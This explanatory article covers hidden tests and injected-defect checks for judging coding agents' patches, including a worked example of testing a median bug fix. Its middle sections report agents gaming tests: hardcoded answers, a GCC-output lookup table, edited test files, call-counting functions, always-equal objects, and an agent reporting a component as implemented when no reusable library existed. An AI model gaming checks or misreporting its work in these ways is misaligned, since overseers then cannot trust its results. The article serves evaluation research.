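# Hidden acceptance tests and injected-defect checks for judging the work of coding agents

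## What hidden tests and injected defects are for

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs a software project's code over many steps to complete a task. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are examples. The agent starts with a task statement, which contains everything the user tells it about the job, including the names of any functions it must provide. It then works in the project's repository (the store of code, tests and documentation) and returns a patch, which is a set of file changes that a standard tool can apply to the original code.

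A patch may fix a bug, refactor code, or add tests. A refactor reorganises the code, for example by merging three copies of a function into one, without changing what the program does. A new test suite adds code that checks the program but leaves the program itself unchanged. Reading a large patch closely takes a skilled person a long time, so evaluators rely heavily on running tests to decide whether to accept the work. Because their verdict can be no better than the tests, they hide some tests so that the agent cannot work towards them, and they plant defects in code to find out how well a set of tests catches them.

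### What a test can show

An automated test is a short program that runs some code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Google's *Testing Overview*, a chapter of the company's book on software engineering, breaks the simplest kind down into a single behaviour, a specific input, an observable output and a controlled environment. Suppose an online shop ships free on orders of 50 euros or more, and the line `return total >= 50` decides which orders qualify. One test calls this code with an order of 80 euros and passes if the answer is "true", and another calls it with 20 euros and passes if the answer is "false". Together they make a small test suite.

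Both tests would also pass if the line read `return total > 50`, which is wrong for the customer who spends exactly 50. More tests would help, but nobody can test everything. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, calculated how long it would take to fully test a circuit in a computer at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each they would have taken more than 10,000 years. Anyone who looks only at inputs and outputs is therefore limited to what he called "testing by sampling", and he concluded that tests can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. A programmer can still prove a function correct by trying every input if the inputs are few enough, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, but not many functions in a working project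 are that small.

Sampling also works less well for software than for manufactured goods. A factory can test one hard drive in a hundred and infer the defect rate of the whole lot. According to MIT course notes on testing, that inference assumes some continuity or uniformity among defects, which software lacks. A program can handle an enormous range of inputs correctly and still fail at a single boundary. For example, the Pentium processor's division bug affected about one division in nine billion.

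### Visible and hidden tests

Suppose the shop's code does contain `total > 50`, and a customer who spent exactly 50 euros complains about a shipping charge. The complaint becomes the task statement. The repository contains the two existing tests, for 20 and 80 euros. These are visible tests, which the agent can read or run while it works. Both already pass despite the bug, so passing them doesn't show that the agent has fixed it.

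The evaluator needs a test for an order of 50 euros and has to decide whether to show it to the agent. Showing it hardly matters in a case this small, since returning "true" for 50 is right however the agent arrives at it. But in a larger program, an agent that can read the expected values can write code that produces them only for the tested inputs. Evaluators therefore use hidden tests, which are acceptance tests that the agent never sees and that decide whether its work is acceptable.

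*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) uses data from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis, where a system called GradeBot ran each homework submission on tests that the students could not read. GradeBot reported only how many tests there were and how many passed. A student whose program failed a test had to go back to the requirements and think again, which was presumably the purpose of hiding the tests.

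Hidden tests need checking too. The evaluator checks them with a reference solution, which is a patch that the evaluator accepts as correct, usually the one the project's own developers wrote. (The research institute Epoch AI, like many papers, calls it the gold patch.) The evaluator runs every test on the original code and again with the reference solution in place. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a fail-to-pass test, and one that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test. In the shop example, the test with the 50-euro order is fail-to-pass, and the tests with the 20-euro and 80-euro orders are pass-to-pass.

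SWE-bench, a collection of tasks from open-source Python projects, grades agents with hidden tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent gets the code and the text of a report from the project's issue tracker, but not the tests. Its patch counts as a solution only if it passes all the fail-to-pass tests, which check that the reported problem is gone, and all the pass-to-pass tests, which check that the agent hasn't broken something else.

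### The two errors a test suite can make

The agent could repair the shop's code with `return total > 49`. All three tests would pass, because a 20-euro order would be charged for shipping and orders of 50 and 80 euros would ship free. But an order of 49.50 would also ship free, which the shop never intended. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes all the tests it is run against, whether or not it is correct. When tests pass incorrect work, as they would here, the error is called a false acceptance.

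Real cases are similar but harder to spot. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, raises an error if a user tries to create a point in the plane with an imaginary coordinate. With one setting switched off, it raised the same error for the harmless point (1, 2). *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines a patch for this bug from a repair tool called CodeStory. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. This removed the unwanted error and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also let users create points with imaginary coordinates. The developers' own fix had repaired the check. Wang and colleagues exposed the difference with one extra test that tried to create such a point.

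Some tests accept faulty programs because they check too little. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that some acceptance tests in earlier research on program repair checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal for "no error", so a patched program could pass even if its output was nonsense.

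The opposite error is a false rejection, in which the tests fail correct work. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that one method accepted an argument called `copy` but ignored it. The project's developers decided to announce that the argument would be removed, and their test passes only if the code issues a warning in one exact wording, including the version numbers. They had settled on that wording in a discussion that the agent could not read. An agent that made the argument work, which is the obvious repair, would fail the test, and so would one that worded the warning differently.

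An evaluator who guards against only one of the two errors can easily make the other worse. Each additional check in a test rules out some wrong programs, but it may also rule out correct ones if the task statement never asked for what it checks. A false acceptance overstates the agent's ability and lets a bug through, while a false rejection understates it and discards good work.

### Defects that test the tests

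Mutation testing can show the shop's owner that the tests for 20 and 80 euros are too weak before another customer complains. Someone takes correct code, makes a small change that breaks it, and runs the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. Here the correct line is `return total >= 50`, and deleting the equals sign gives the mutant `return total > 50`, which brings back the customer's bug. The tests for 20 and 80 euros both pass on the mutant, so it survives them. The test for 50 euros fails, which kills the mutant.

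The mutation score is the share of mutants that a test suite kills. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as |K| / |C − D|, where K is the set of killed mutants, C the set of mutants that compile, and D the duplicates among them. Strictly, the score should also exclude equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program, but the paper treats them as rare enough to ignore. Two more mutants of the shop's line are `return total <= 50` and `return True`. The original pair of tests kills both but misses `return total > 50`, so it scores two out of three. Adding the test for 50 euros raises the score to three out of three, but `return total > 49` would still pass all three tests. The score doesn't reflect this gap because that change was not among the mutants.

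Evaluators run tests on code in both methods, but they use hidden tests to judge the code and injected defects to judge the tests. With hidden tests, the evaluator trusts the tests and checks whether the code passes. With mutants, which are versions of the code with injected defects, the evaluator already knows which code is right and which is wrong, and checks whether the tests pass the right code and fail the wrong code. A suite that fails the reference solution rejects at least one correct program, and a suite that passes a mutant with a true defect accepts at least one wrong program. This check works no matter who wrote the suite, so an evaluator can use mutants to check the hidden tests before judging an agent's patch, and to check the agent's own tests when the task was to write tests.

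Both checks test only a sample of possible programs. Mutants are a few of the practically endless wrong programs, and the reference solution is one correct program when there may be many others. The scikit-learn test passed on its reference solution, as every fail-to-pass test must by definition, so that result couldn't show that the test was unfair to other people's solutions.

### What to check for each deliverable

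Fixes, refactors and test suites need different combinations of these checks. The last column of the table shows why one check is not enough.

| Deliverable | What correct work does | How the evaluator checks it | What gets past half of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Changes the faulty behaviour and keeps the rest | Runs fail-to-pass tests and pass-to-pass tests | An empty patch passes every pass-to-pass test |
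| Refactor | Keeps all behaviour and changes the structure | Runs tests before and after the change, and reviews the structure separately | An empty patch passes every test of existing behaviour |
| Test suite | Passes on correct code and fails on defective code | Runs the suite on the correct program, then on mutants | A test that compares nothing passes on correct code; a test that always fails kills every mutant |

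Hidden tests work least well for refactors. If the task is to merge three copies of a function into one, a test that checks only results cannot tell whether the agent did it, because the code returns the same results either way. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI benchmark that includes 70 refactoring tasks and 90 test-writing tasks, therefore adds a review by a language model. The benchmark first runs the project's tests before and after the agent's change, together with hidden tests written for the task, and confirms that the agent has not changed any test files. The model then grades the patch against a checklist written by software engineers, with items such as whether the old definitions and unused imports are gone.

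For test-writing tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues run the agent's tests twice, once on working code and once with the relevant code replaced by a stub that does nothing. The tests must pass the first time and fail the second. This is the crudest form of mutation testing. In the shop example, the test for 80 euros would fail on a stub, but it doesn't catch the defect `return total > 50`. Tests that meet both conditions depend on the code in question, but they may still miss subtler mistakes. The benchmark again uses a checklist to grade how thoroughly the tests cover the required behaviour.

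### Where the methods come from

Defect injection is the older of the two methods. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, argued that tests which uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones, which is why one-character defects are worth planting. Budd (1980), in *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data*, credits the concept to Lipton, his adviser. The case for separate acceptance tests grew out of work on repair tools that, before today's language models, tried edits until the tests passed. In 2015 Qi and colleagues re-examined GenProg, a tool with 55 reported fixes for 105 defects, and found correct patches for only 2. Nearly all of its plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality. The same year Smith and colleagues built patches for 998 buggy student programs with one test suite and judged them with another. The patches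 often broke behaviour that the first suite had barely tested, a problem they called overfitting, after the term in machine learning. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, applied hidden tests to language models working on whole repositories. Earlier benchmarks such as HumanEval (2021) had mostly set short self-contained problems, while *SWE-bench* has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. Later benchmarks use hidden tests for more than bug reports. *SWE-Bench ProMax* grades refactors that span 11.4 files on average, and the best model in its experiments resolved 41.2% of them.

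## Why passing the visible tests overstates correctness

A coding agent that can run the visible tests usually keeps editing until they pass, or writes several versions and submits the one that passes the most. The evaluator therefore receives only work that those tests have already filtered, which makes a pass weaker evidence of correctness even though the tests haven't changed.

### The arithmetic of selection

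Suppose an agent writes 100 candidate programs for a task, and 20 of them are correct. All the correct programs pass the visible tests, and so do 10% of the wrong ones, by luck. Then 8 of the 80 wrong programs pass, and 20 of the 28 passing programs (71%) are correct. Now suppose the agent looks at the failures and revises the wrong programs until 90% of them pass, without making any of them correct. Then 72 wrong programs pass, and 20 of the 92 passing programs (22%) are correct.

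In general, if c is the share of candidates that are correct and f is the share of wrong candidates that pass, the share of passing candidates that are correct is

c / (c + (1 − c) × f)

When f reaches 1, this comes to c, and running the tests has told the evaluator nothing.

Real revision also repairs some programs. If it made 40 of the 80 wrong programs correct and 90% of the other 40 passed, then 60 of the 96 passing programs (62.5%) would be correct. The agent would have produced three times as many correct programs as before, but a pass would be weaker evidence of correctness than it was for the first drafts. So f depends on how the agent works as well as on the tests, and an evaluator who measures it on first drafts can't assume it holds after revision. Hidden tests avoid this problem because the agent has no results to revise against, although some wrong patches pass them too.

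*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which selection by visible test scores favored a lookup table over a real compiler. The agent Codex wrote a C compiler inside AIDE, a search program that stores many versions of the code and develops the ones that score best on the visible tests. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. For another version, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already on the machine, and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. That version only looked up its input in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it.

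### Three ways to pass without being correct

The lookup table is an extreme case. A wrong program can also pass because the agent misunderstood part of the task or made an ordinary mistake that the visible tests don't cover. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) gives an example from a set of programming problems where the model saw up to three tests and the rest were hidden. The task was to calculate the total time a target stays poisoned, given the times of the attacks and how long each dose lasts. The model wrote a general method that mishandled overlapping doses. For attacks at seconds 1 and 2, with doses that last two seconds each, the code returns two seconds instead of three. None of the visible tests had overlapping doses.

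The agent may also shape its code around the cases the tests exercise. This is overfitting, which Smith and colleagues found in older repair tools. The agent may well be trying to do the job, but it treats the visible tests as the specification. In one attempt to fix Carbon, a date library, the agent noticed that the tests set certain conversion factors to their default values and expected calendar arithmetic, so it planned a branch that checks for those defaults.

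An agent can also deliberately make the tests pass in a way that plainly doesn't do the task. Khalifa and colleagues asked a model for a function that finds the largest divisor of n below n. The two visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The model wrote `return 1` and explained in a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass. Other exploits change the tests instead of the program.

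Overfitting and exploitation are hard to tell apart at scale. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), the source of the Carbon example, reports an automated review of attempts at software tasks by one of the team's own models. The review looked for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. The most common was code specialised to the visible tests, which appeared in 30% of attempts. Tampering with the tests appeared in about 4%, and tampering with the machinery that runs them in about 8%. But the 30% covers any branch that depends on a visible test, from the Carbon condition to a stored answer for one exact input, so it can't be divided into overfitting and exploitation.

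Attempts that specialised the code also passed the tests that graded the task less often than average, at about 52% compared with 60% of all attempts. This difference doesn't show that the special cases caused the failures, because the model may have used them mainly when it couldn't solve the task properly. The only suspicious behaviours associated with an above-average pass rate involved searching for the published fix.

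### Measuring the gap on large programs

Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how far visible tests overstate correctness when an agent writes a whole program. It has 30 tasks (although the full list has 31 entries), ranging from a JSON parser with a reference implementation of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel with one of about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and an average of 59 visible tests. The benchmark then runs an average of 93 hidden tests on the result.

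Each visible test checks one feature. A database, for example, has separate tests for selecting rows, joining two tables, and grouping results. The hidden tests combine these features, so one might join two tables and then group the rows by a column from one of them. The hidden tests are not allowed to add requirements, and the specification warns that users will combine features. The reference implementation passes both sets, so any program that fully meets the specification should too.

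The measure is the visible-hidden gap:

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

In one database run, the agent's program passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each kind of operation, and the pieces didn't share information, so the grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had brought in.

Across roughly 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and the open-source tool OpenCode, visible scores were close to the maximum almost everywhere, while hidden scores varied widely. The gap between them grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in code size. That figure is for the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, so it describes the runs with the largest gaps rather than typical ones. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Still, the worst gap was 21 points for programs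 under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. A larger program has more places where its parts must work together, and a suite that checks one feature at a time hardly tests them.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, but even the best had some gap. Stronger and weaker models had nearly the same visible scores, so an evaluator who saw only those scores could hardly have told them apart.

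The search strategy had a less consistent effect. Besides AIDE, Zhao and colleagues tried Linear, which repeatedly revises a single version, and Autoresearch, which does the same but keeps the best version so far. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three strategies. Codex got its best hidden scores with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

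The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the worst gaps often grew as it went on. An earlier study by the same group, appended to the paper, found that the gap widened more clearly when agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each piece of code ran on its own, and the researchers privately measured whether it sped up the training of a full model. The success rate on the public measure was 26.4 percentage points higher than on the private one after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100. The selection arithmetic predicts this widening if later revisions turn more failures into lucky passes than into correct programs.

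Showing the agent better tests doesn't reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The extra tests seem to help when the agent could have written the missing code but had no reason to notice it was missing, and to do little when the agent can't make the features work together.

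### Whether the gap measures cheating

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive gap as a sign of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was supposed to capture. Khalifa and colleagues are more careful, and point out that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of cheating, because ordinary mistakes produce the same result.

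A coding agent can score lower on hidden tests than on visible ones without having gamed the visible tests, simply because the hidden tests are harder. Suppose the agent builds a database in which each feature works 90% of the time, independently of the others. If each visible test uses one feature, the database passes about 90% of them. If each hidden test needs four features, it passes only 0.9⁴ of them, or about 66%, which is a gap of 24 points.

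*SpecBench* also suggests that a gap between visible and hidden pass rates can come from a blind spot in the tests used during development, rather than from an agent exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a standard GCC test suite of over 900 programs. The compiler wasn't developed against SpecBench's visible tests, so the agent can't have exploited them, yet it passed 97.8% of them and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 check for such errors, and it's a stretch to say that these tests only combine features the visible tests already cover. Zhao and colleagues reasonably attribute the gap to the GCC suite, which checks only valid programs.

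A small gap doesn't prove that the work was honest either. Some of the compilers in the study had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all and failed both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample of programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that didn't work together or from missed edge cases. Their measurements are good evidence that visible scores overstate correctness, but much weaker evidence about what causes the overstatement.

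Someone has to examine the work to find the cause, and even then it is often unclear. Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to flag solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. Its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, used nine model judges to decide whether agents with internet access had cheated. For the three stronger models, the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks. Asking the agent doesn't settle the question either, because UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. It suggests that some may have misunderstood what was allowed.

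### Tasks that expose exploitation

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by using tasks that let them tell an honest pass from a dishonest one. Khalifa and colleagues used the Countdown numbers game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model gets one file with the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and another with the test. It can edit both. A hidden check compares the answer with the original numbers and target. If an answer passes the test file but fails the hidden check, the model has tampered with the files. In one game the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. A model that couldn't find a solution changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Another rewrote the test to accept any answer.

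They used this game to show that selection can also teach a model to cheat. They collected sample solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test file, about 1.2% of which had passed by tampering. They fine-tuned several smaller models on these samples and then trained them further, with a reward for every passing test. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then cheated in 96% of its answers. It did not learn to cheat from the reward training alone, and it hardly cheated when the researchers removed the tampered samples before fine-tuning.

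The habit carried over to ordinary programming problems in a different form. Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that the monitor flagged as cheating rose from 3% to 38% for this model. This share excludes solutions that failed the visible tests, because otherwise a model too weak to pass any would appear not to cheat.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes honest success impossible by using a language model to alter the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the task. A "one-off" change replaces a single expected value, so a test that required `f(2) == 4` now requires `f(2) == 5`. A "conflicting" change keeps the original line and adds the contradictory one, so no ordinary function can satisfy both. The agents could read and edit the tests, but any pass counts as cheating because they were instructed to follow the task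 description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions of SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting versions. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions of LiveCodeBench's short, self-contained problems. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, including a function that counts its calls so that it can return a different result for the same input the second time, and an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

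More capable models generally cheated more on the impossible SWE-bench tasks, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results. Both findings can be true if the gap mainly reflects skill and the impossible tasks mainly reflect what a model does when skill can't help.

GPT-5's cheating rate also depended heavily on the set-up, as these results from Zhong and colleagues show.

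| Change to the set-up | Conflicting tasks from | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, which was impossible when the two conflicted. An agent that chose to pass the tests was arguably following half of its instructions, so high cheating rates under loose wording are weak evidence of bad intent. The 54% rate under strict wording is harder to excuse. Averaged over all the models, letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

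In *ImpossibleBench*, making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but didn't prevent other ways of cheating. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero, though agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. According to a footnote in the paper, most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from agents that had written unusually accommodating code in case of unexpected tests. So even in this benchmark, passing a hidden test isn't always a sign of cheating.

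Some of the altered tests were faulty. Zhong and colleagues ran the original fix and an empty patch against each altered SWE-bench test and discarded the task if either passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. That check can't detect a test file that fails everything because it is broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of how rewarding misbehaviour in training affects models, reused the benchmark and excluded 54 of its 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of its 348 conflicting ones because those tasks' altered test files didn't compile, crashed when loaded, or lacked a file they needed. Since broken test files are harder to pass, these tasks probably made the published cheating rates too low.

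Zhong and colleagues tested models from 2025. Newer models still cheat, though apparently less often. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from the company's own set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when instructed not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. These figures aren't comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench* because the tasks are different.

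Cheating can also heavily distort an ordinary capability measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

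### Passing every test without delivering the work

Overfitting can also affect where an agent puts its code. The essay *The Check Becomes the Spec* describes an experiment in which agents that could use a concealed set of tests got near-perfect scores but didn't deliver the library they had been asked for. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), the paper on which the essay is based, supports the claim but reports more mixed results.

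Ma and colleagues at Microsoft asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library in a different web framework. In six runs, the agent had no access to the 222 acceptance tests. In the other twelve, it could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. The tests weren't fully hidden in those twelve runs, because the agent could revise its work until the tests passed.

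Without access to the tests, the agents passed between 148 and 189 of them and always delivered a real but unfinished library. With access, eleven of the twelve runs passed 221 or all 222 of them. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests and passed 161. The tests operated a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In seven of the twelve runs, the agent built at least one major function, such as sorting or selection, directly into that page and either left the library's version unused or never wrote one. GPT-5.5 accounted for five of the seven. In four of its six runs, Claude passed all 222 tests with a library that the page used.

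To confirm this, Ma and colleagues planted defects in the finished work by replacing the library's code for resizing columns with code that does nothing, then reran the 29 resizing tests. In a Claude run that had used the library properly, 12 tests failed. In a GPT-5.5 run, all 29 still passed because the page had its own copy of the code. Another GPT-5.5 run had no library to disable because the agent had put everything into one file of 1,758 lines. The agent reported the component as implemented, with 222 tests passed.

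Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, since the tests were fair and the agents did produce the behaviour that the tests checked. But the tests didn't check whether anyone else could reuse the code, which was the point of the task. With one task, two agents and three runs in each condition, the experiment can't show how common the problem is. *The Check Becomes the Spec* recommends importing the library from outside, as a new user would, which would have caught the problem.

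## Writing hidden tests for a bug fix

Suppose a program uses this function to find the median of a list, which is the middle value once the numbers are in order:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function returns the correct median for lists of odd length. For lists of even length, it returns the larger of the two middle values instead of their average. A user reports that the list 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 3 instead of 2.5.

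To turn the bug report into a task for a coding agent, the evaluator freezes the starting code, writes the task statement and obtains a reference solution. The evaluator then uses the statement to list the requirements, writes at least one hidden test for each, and chooses pass-to-pass tests. Finally, the evaluator validates the whole set and freezes it. Taking the requirements from the reference solution instead would tie the tests to one developer's way of fixing the bug.

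### The code, the statement and the reference solution

Freezing the starting code means recording the exact version of the repository and of everything it needs to run, including the language and every library. Evaluators usually keep these in a container, a packaged environment that can be started afresh on any machine. Without a fixed environment, tests can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. *Veritas* (2026) reran 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. In the environment it used, the reference solutions failed their own tests on 22 tasks and produced no verdict on 10 more.

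The evaluator can use the user's report unedited as the task statement or write a new one. An unedited report shows how the agent handles real requests, but many reports leave out something the tests depend on. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a large collection of tasks from public repositories, uses a language model to score each report from 0 to 3 for vagueness and treats a score of 2 or 3 as underspecified. Rewriting the report can add the missing details. For example, if a hidden test calls a function that doesn't exist yet, the statement has to give the function's name and arguments. The report about the median bug needs little editing because the word "median" specifies which rule to apply. Without that word, a patch that returned the mean would be a fair reading of the report's example.

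The reference solution can be the fix that the project's developers adopted or a new one. The developers' fix has been through review and real use, but it may include unrelated changes, and the agent may have seen it in training. A new fix avoids both problems but has had fewer critical readers. For the median, the reference solution replaces the last line of the function with:

```python
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
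    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[middle]
    return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
```

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the test author and the reference solution author work in separate workspaces, so that the tests follow the specification instead of just copying the solution.

### Listing the requirements

The evaluator then reads the statement and lists everything a correct patch must do. The median fix has three requirements. For a list of even length, the function must return the number halfway between the two middle values in sorted order. For a list of odd length, it must return what it returned before. It must also leave the caller's list unchanged, as the starting code does. A patch that sorts the list in place would violate this last requirement.

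The empty list doesn't belong among the requirements. The starting code crashes on it, and whoever writes the reference solution might add a helpful error message, but the user didn't ask for one. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, describes the general relation by writing B(X) for the set of behaviours that something pins down. With T for the tests, P for the statement and G for the reference solution,

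B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

The reference solution does everything the statement requires and also makes choices that the statement leaves open. A test for one of those choices violates the first inclusion and rejects correct work, as the scikit-learn test for the exact wording of a warning did.

*Relic* (2026) states that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If the task statement asks for a program that reads any valid JSON file, a hidden test can fairly use a JSON file the agent has never seen. A test with a YAML file is unfair if the statement asks only for JSON and CSV.

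Benchmark builders enforce this rule in several ways. *GameEngineBench* (2026) links 1,032 of its 1,114 hidden tests to the stated requirement each one checks. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) draws its tasks from real coding sessions, where the requirements are scattered through a conversation and have to be compiled into a list. A language model that didn't compile the list must confirm that it is complete and that the agent will see every acceptance condition. A plan from the conversation counts as a requirement only if the user explicitly adopted it. In *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark of server programs, a reviewing agent removed 113 candidate tests, most often because they depended on reading too much into the task, made unsupported assertions or exposed a gap in the written contract.

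### Old tests or new ones

If the bug comes from a project's history, the developers probably wrote tests when they fixed it. Those tests already exist and come from people who know the code. But the developers wrote them for their own fix, so the tests may call internal functions that no other fix would contain, and they may not even detect the bug. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) reran the developers' tests for 293 Java tasks from two benchmarks and found that some passed both before and after the fix. It removed duplicates and tasks without a fail-to-pass test, leaving 250 tasks.

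New tests can follow the statement closely, but they take up experts' time. In *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), which covers apps for the OpenHarmony operating system, curators write every test by hand from the task description and the expected behaviour. For a bug fix, the test must reproduce the reported failure on the faulty version, and at least two curators validate it independently. An evaluator who has usable developer tests can keep the ones that match a requirement and write new tests for the remaining requirements.

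### Unit tests or end-to-end tests

A unit test calls one function directly, while an end-to-end test operates the program as a user would. For example, if a monthly sales report includes the median, a unit test calls `median`, and an end-to-end test generates the report and reads the median from it.

The unit test is faster and locates the fault more precisely, but it can call only functions whose names the agent knows. The end-to-end test leaves the agent free to reorganise the code, but another part of the program can mask the bug, for instance if the report rounds 2.5 up to 3. For most bug fixes it makes sense to test through whatever interface the statement names or the repository already offers, and no deeper.

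AI Engineer's *DeepSWE* (2026), the write-up of a talk by James Shi of the data company Datacurve, illustrates this with a function that must accept both immediate and delayed callbacks (code that the caller gives it to run). The test gives the function a callback that takes ten milliseconds and checks that the callback's work has finished by the time the function completes. It does not restrict how the function waits.

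A test that checks only the final result can miss an earlier fault. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests video game rules, such as how high a step a character can climb, at every tick of the simulation. Checking only the state at the end of each run let 236 of 666 deliberately broken solutions pass.

### Choosing the inputs

The simplest hidden test is a fixed example with a known answer, but the user's own example is a weak test. A patch that returns the mean for lists of even length passes it, because the mean and median of 1, 2, 3, 4 are both 2.5. A patch that averages the two middle entries without sorting first also passes, because the list is already in order.

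A test that uses the list 10, 1, 3, 2 fails both patches. Sorted, the list is 1, 2, 3, 10, so the correct median is 2.5. The patch that computes the mean returns 4, and the patch that averages the two middle entries without sorting returns 2. To choose such an input, the evaluator thinks of plausible mistakes and looks for a case where each gives a different answer from the correct code.

There is still a hole. The correct answer is 2.5 in both the user's example and the hidden one, so a patch that returns 2.5 for every even list passes. A second hidden test with six numbers and a different answer closes it:

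| Version of the function | 1, 2, 3, 4 (user's example) | 10, 1, 3, 2 (hidden) | 5, 20, 1, 9, 4, 2 (hidden) | 7, 1, 3 (existing test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Starting code | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Reference solution | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Mean for even lists | 2.5 | 4 | 6.83 | 3 |
| Middle entries of even lists, unsorted | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2.5 for every even list | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

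All three wrong patches pass the user's example and the existing test. Che and colleagues measured the same weakness on a larger scale. Their agents can run one public scenario per task. For example, the public scenario may have a character walk up to a step from one side, while the hidden scenarios have it approach from the other side or add a wall. Of the 666 broken solutions, 508 passed the public scenario.

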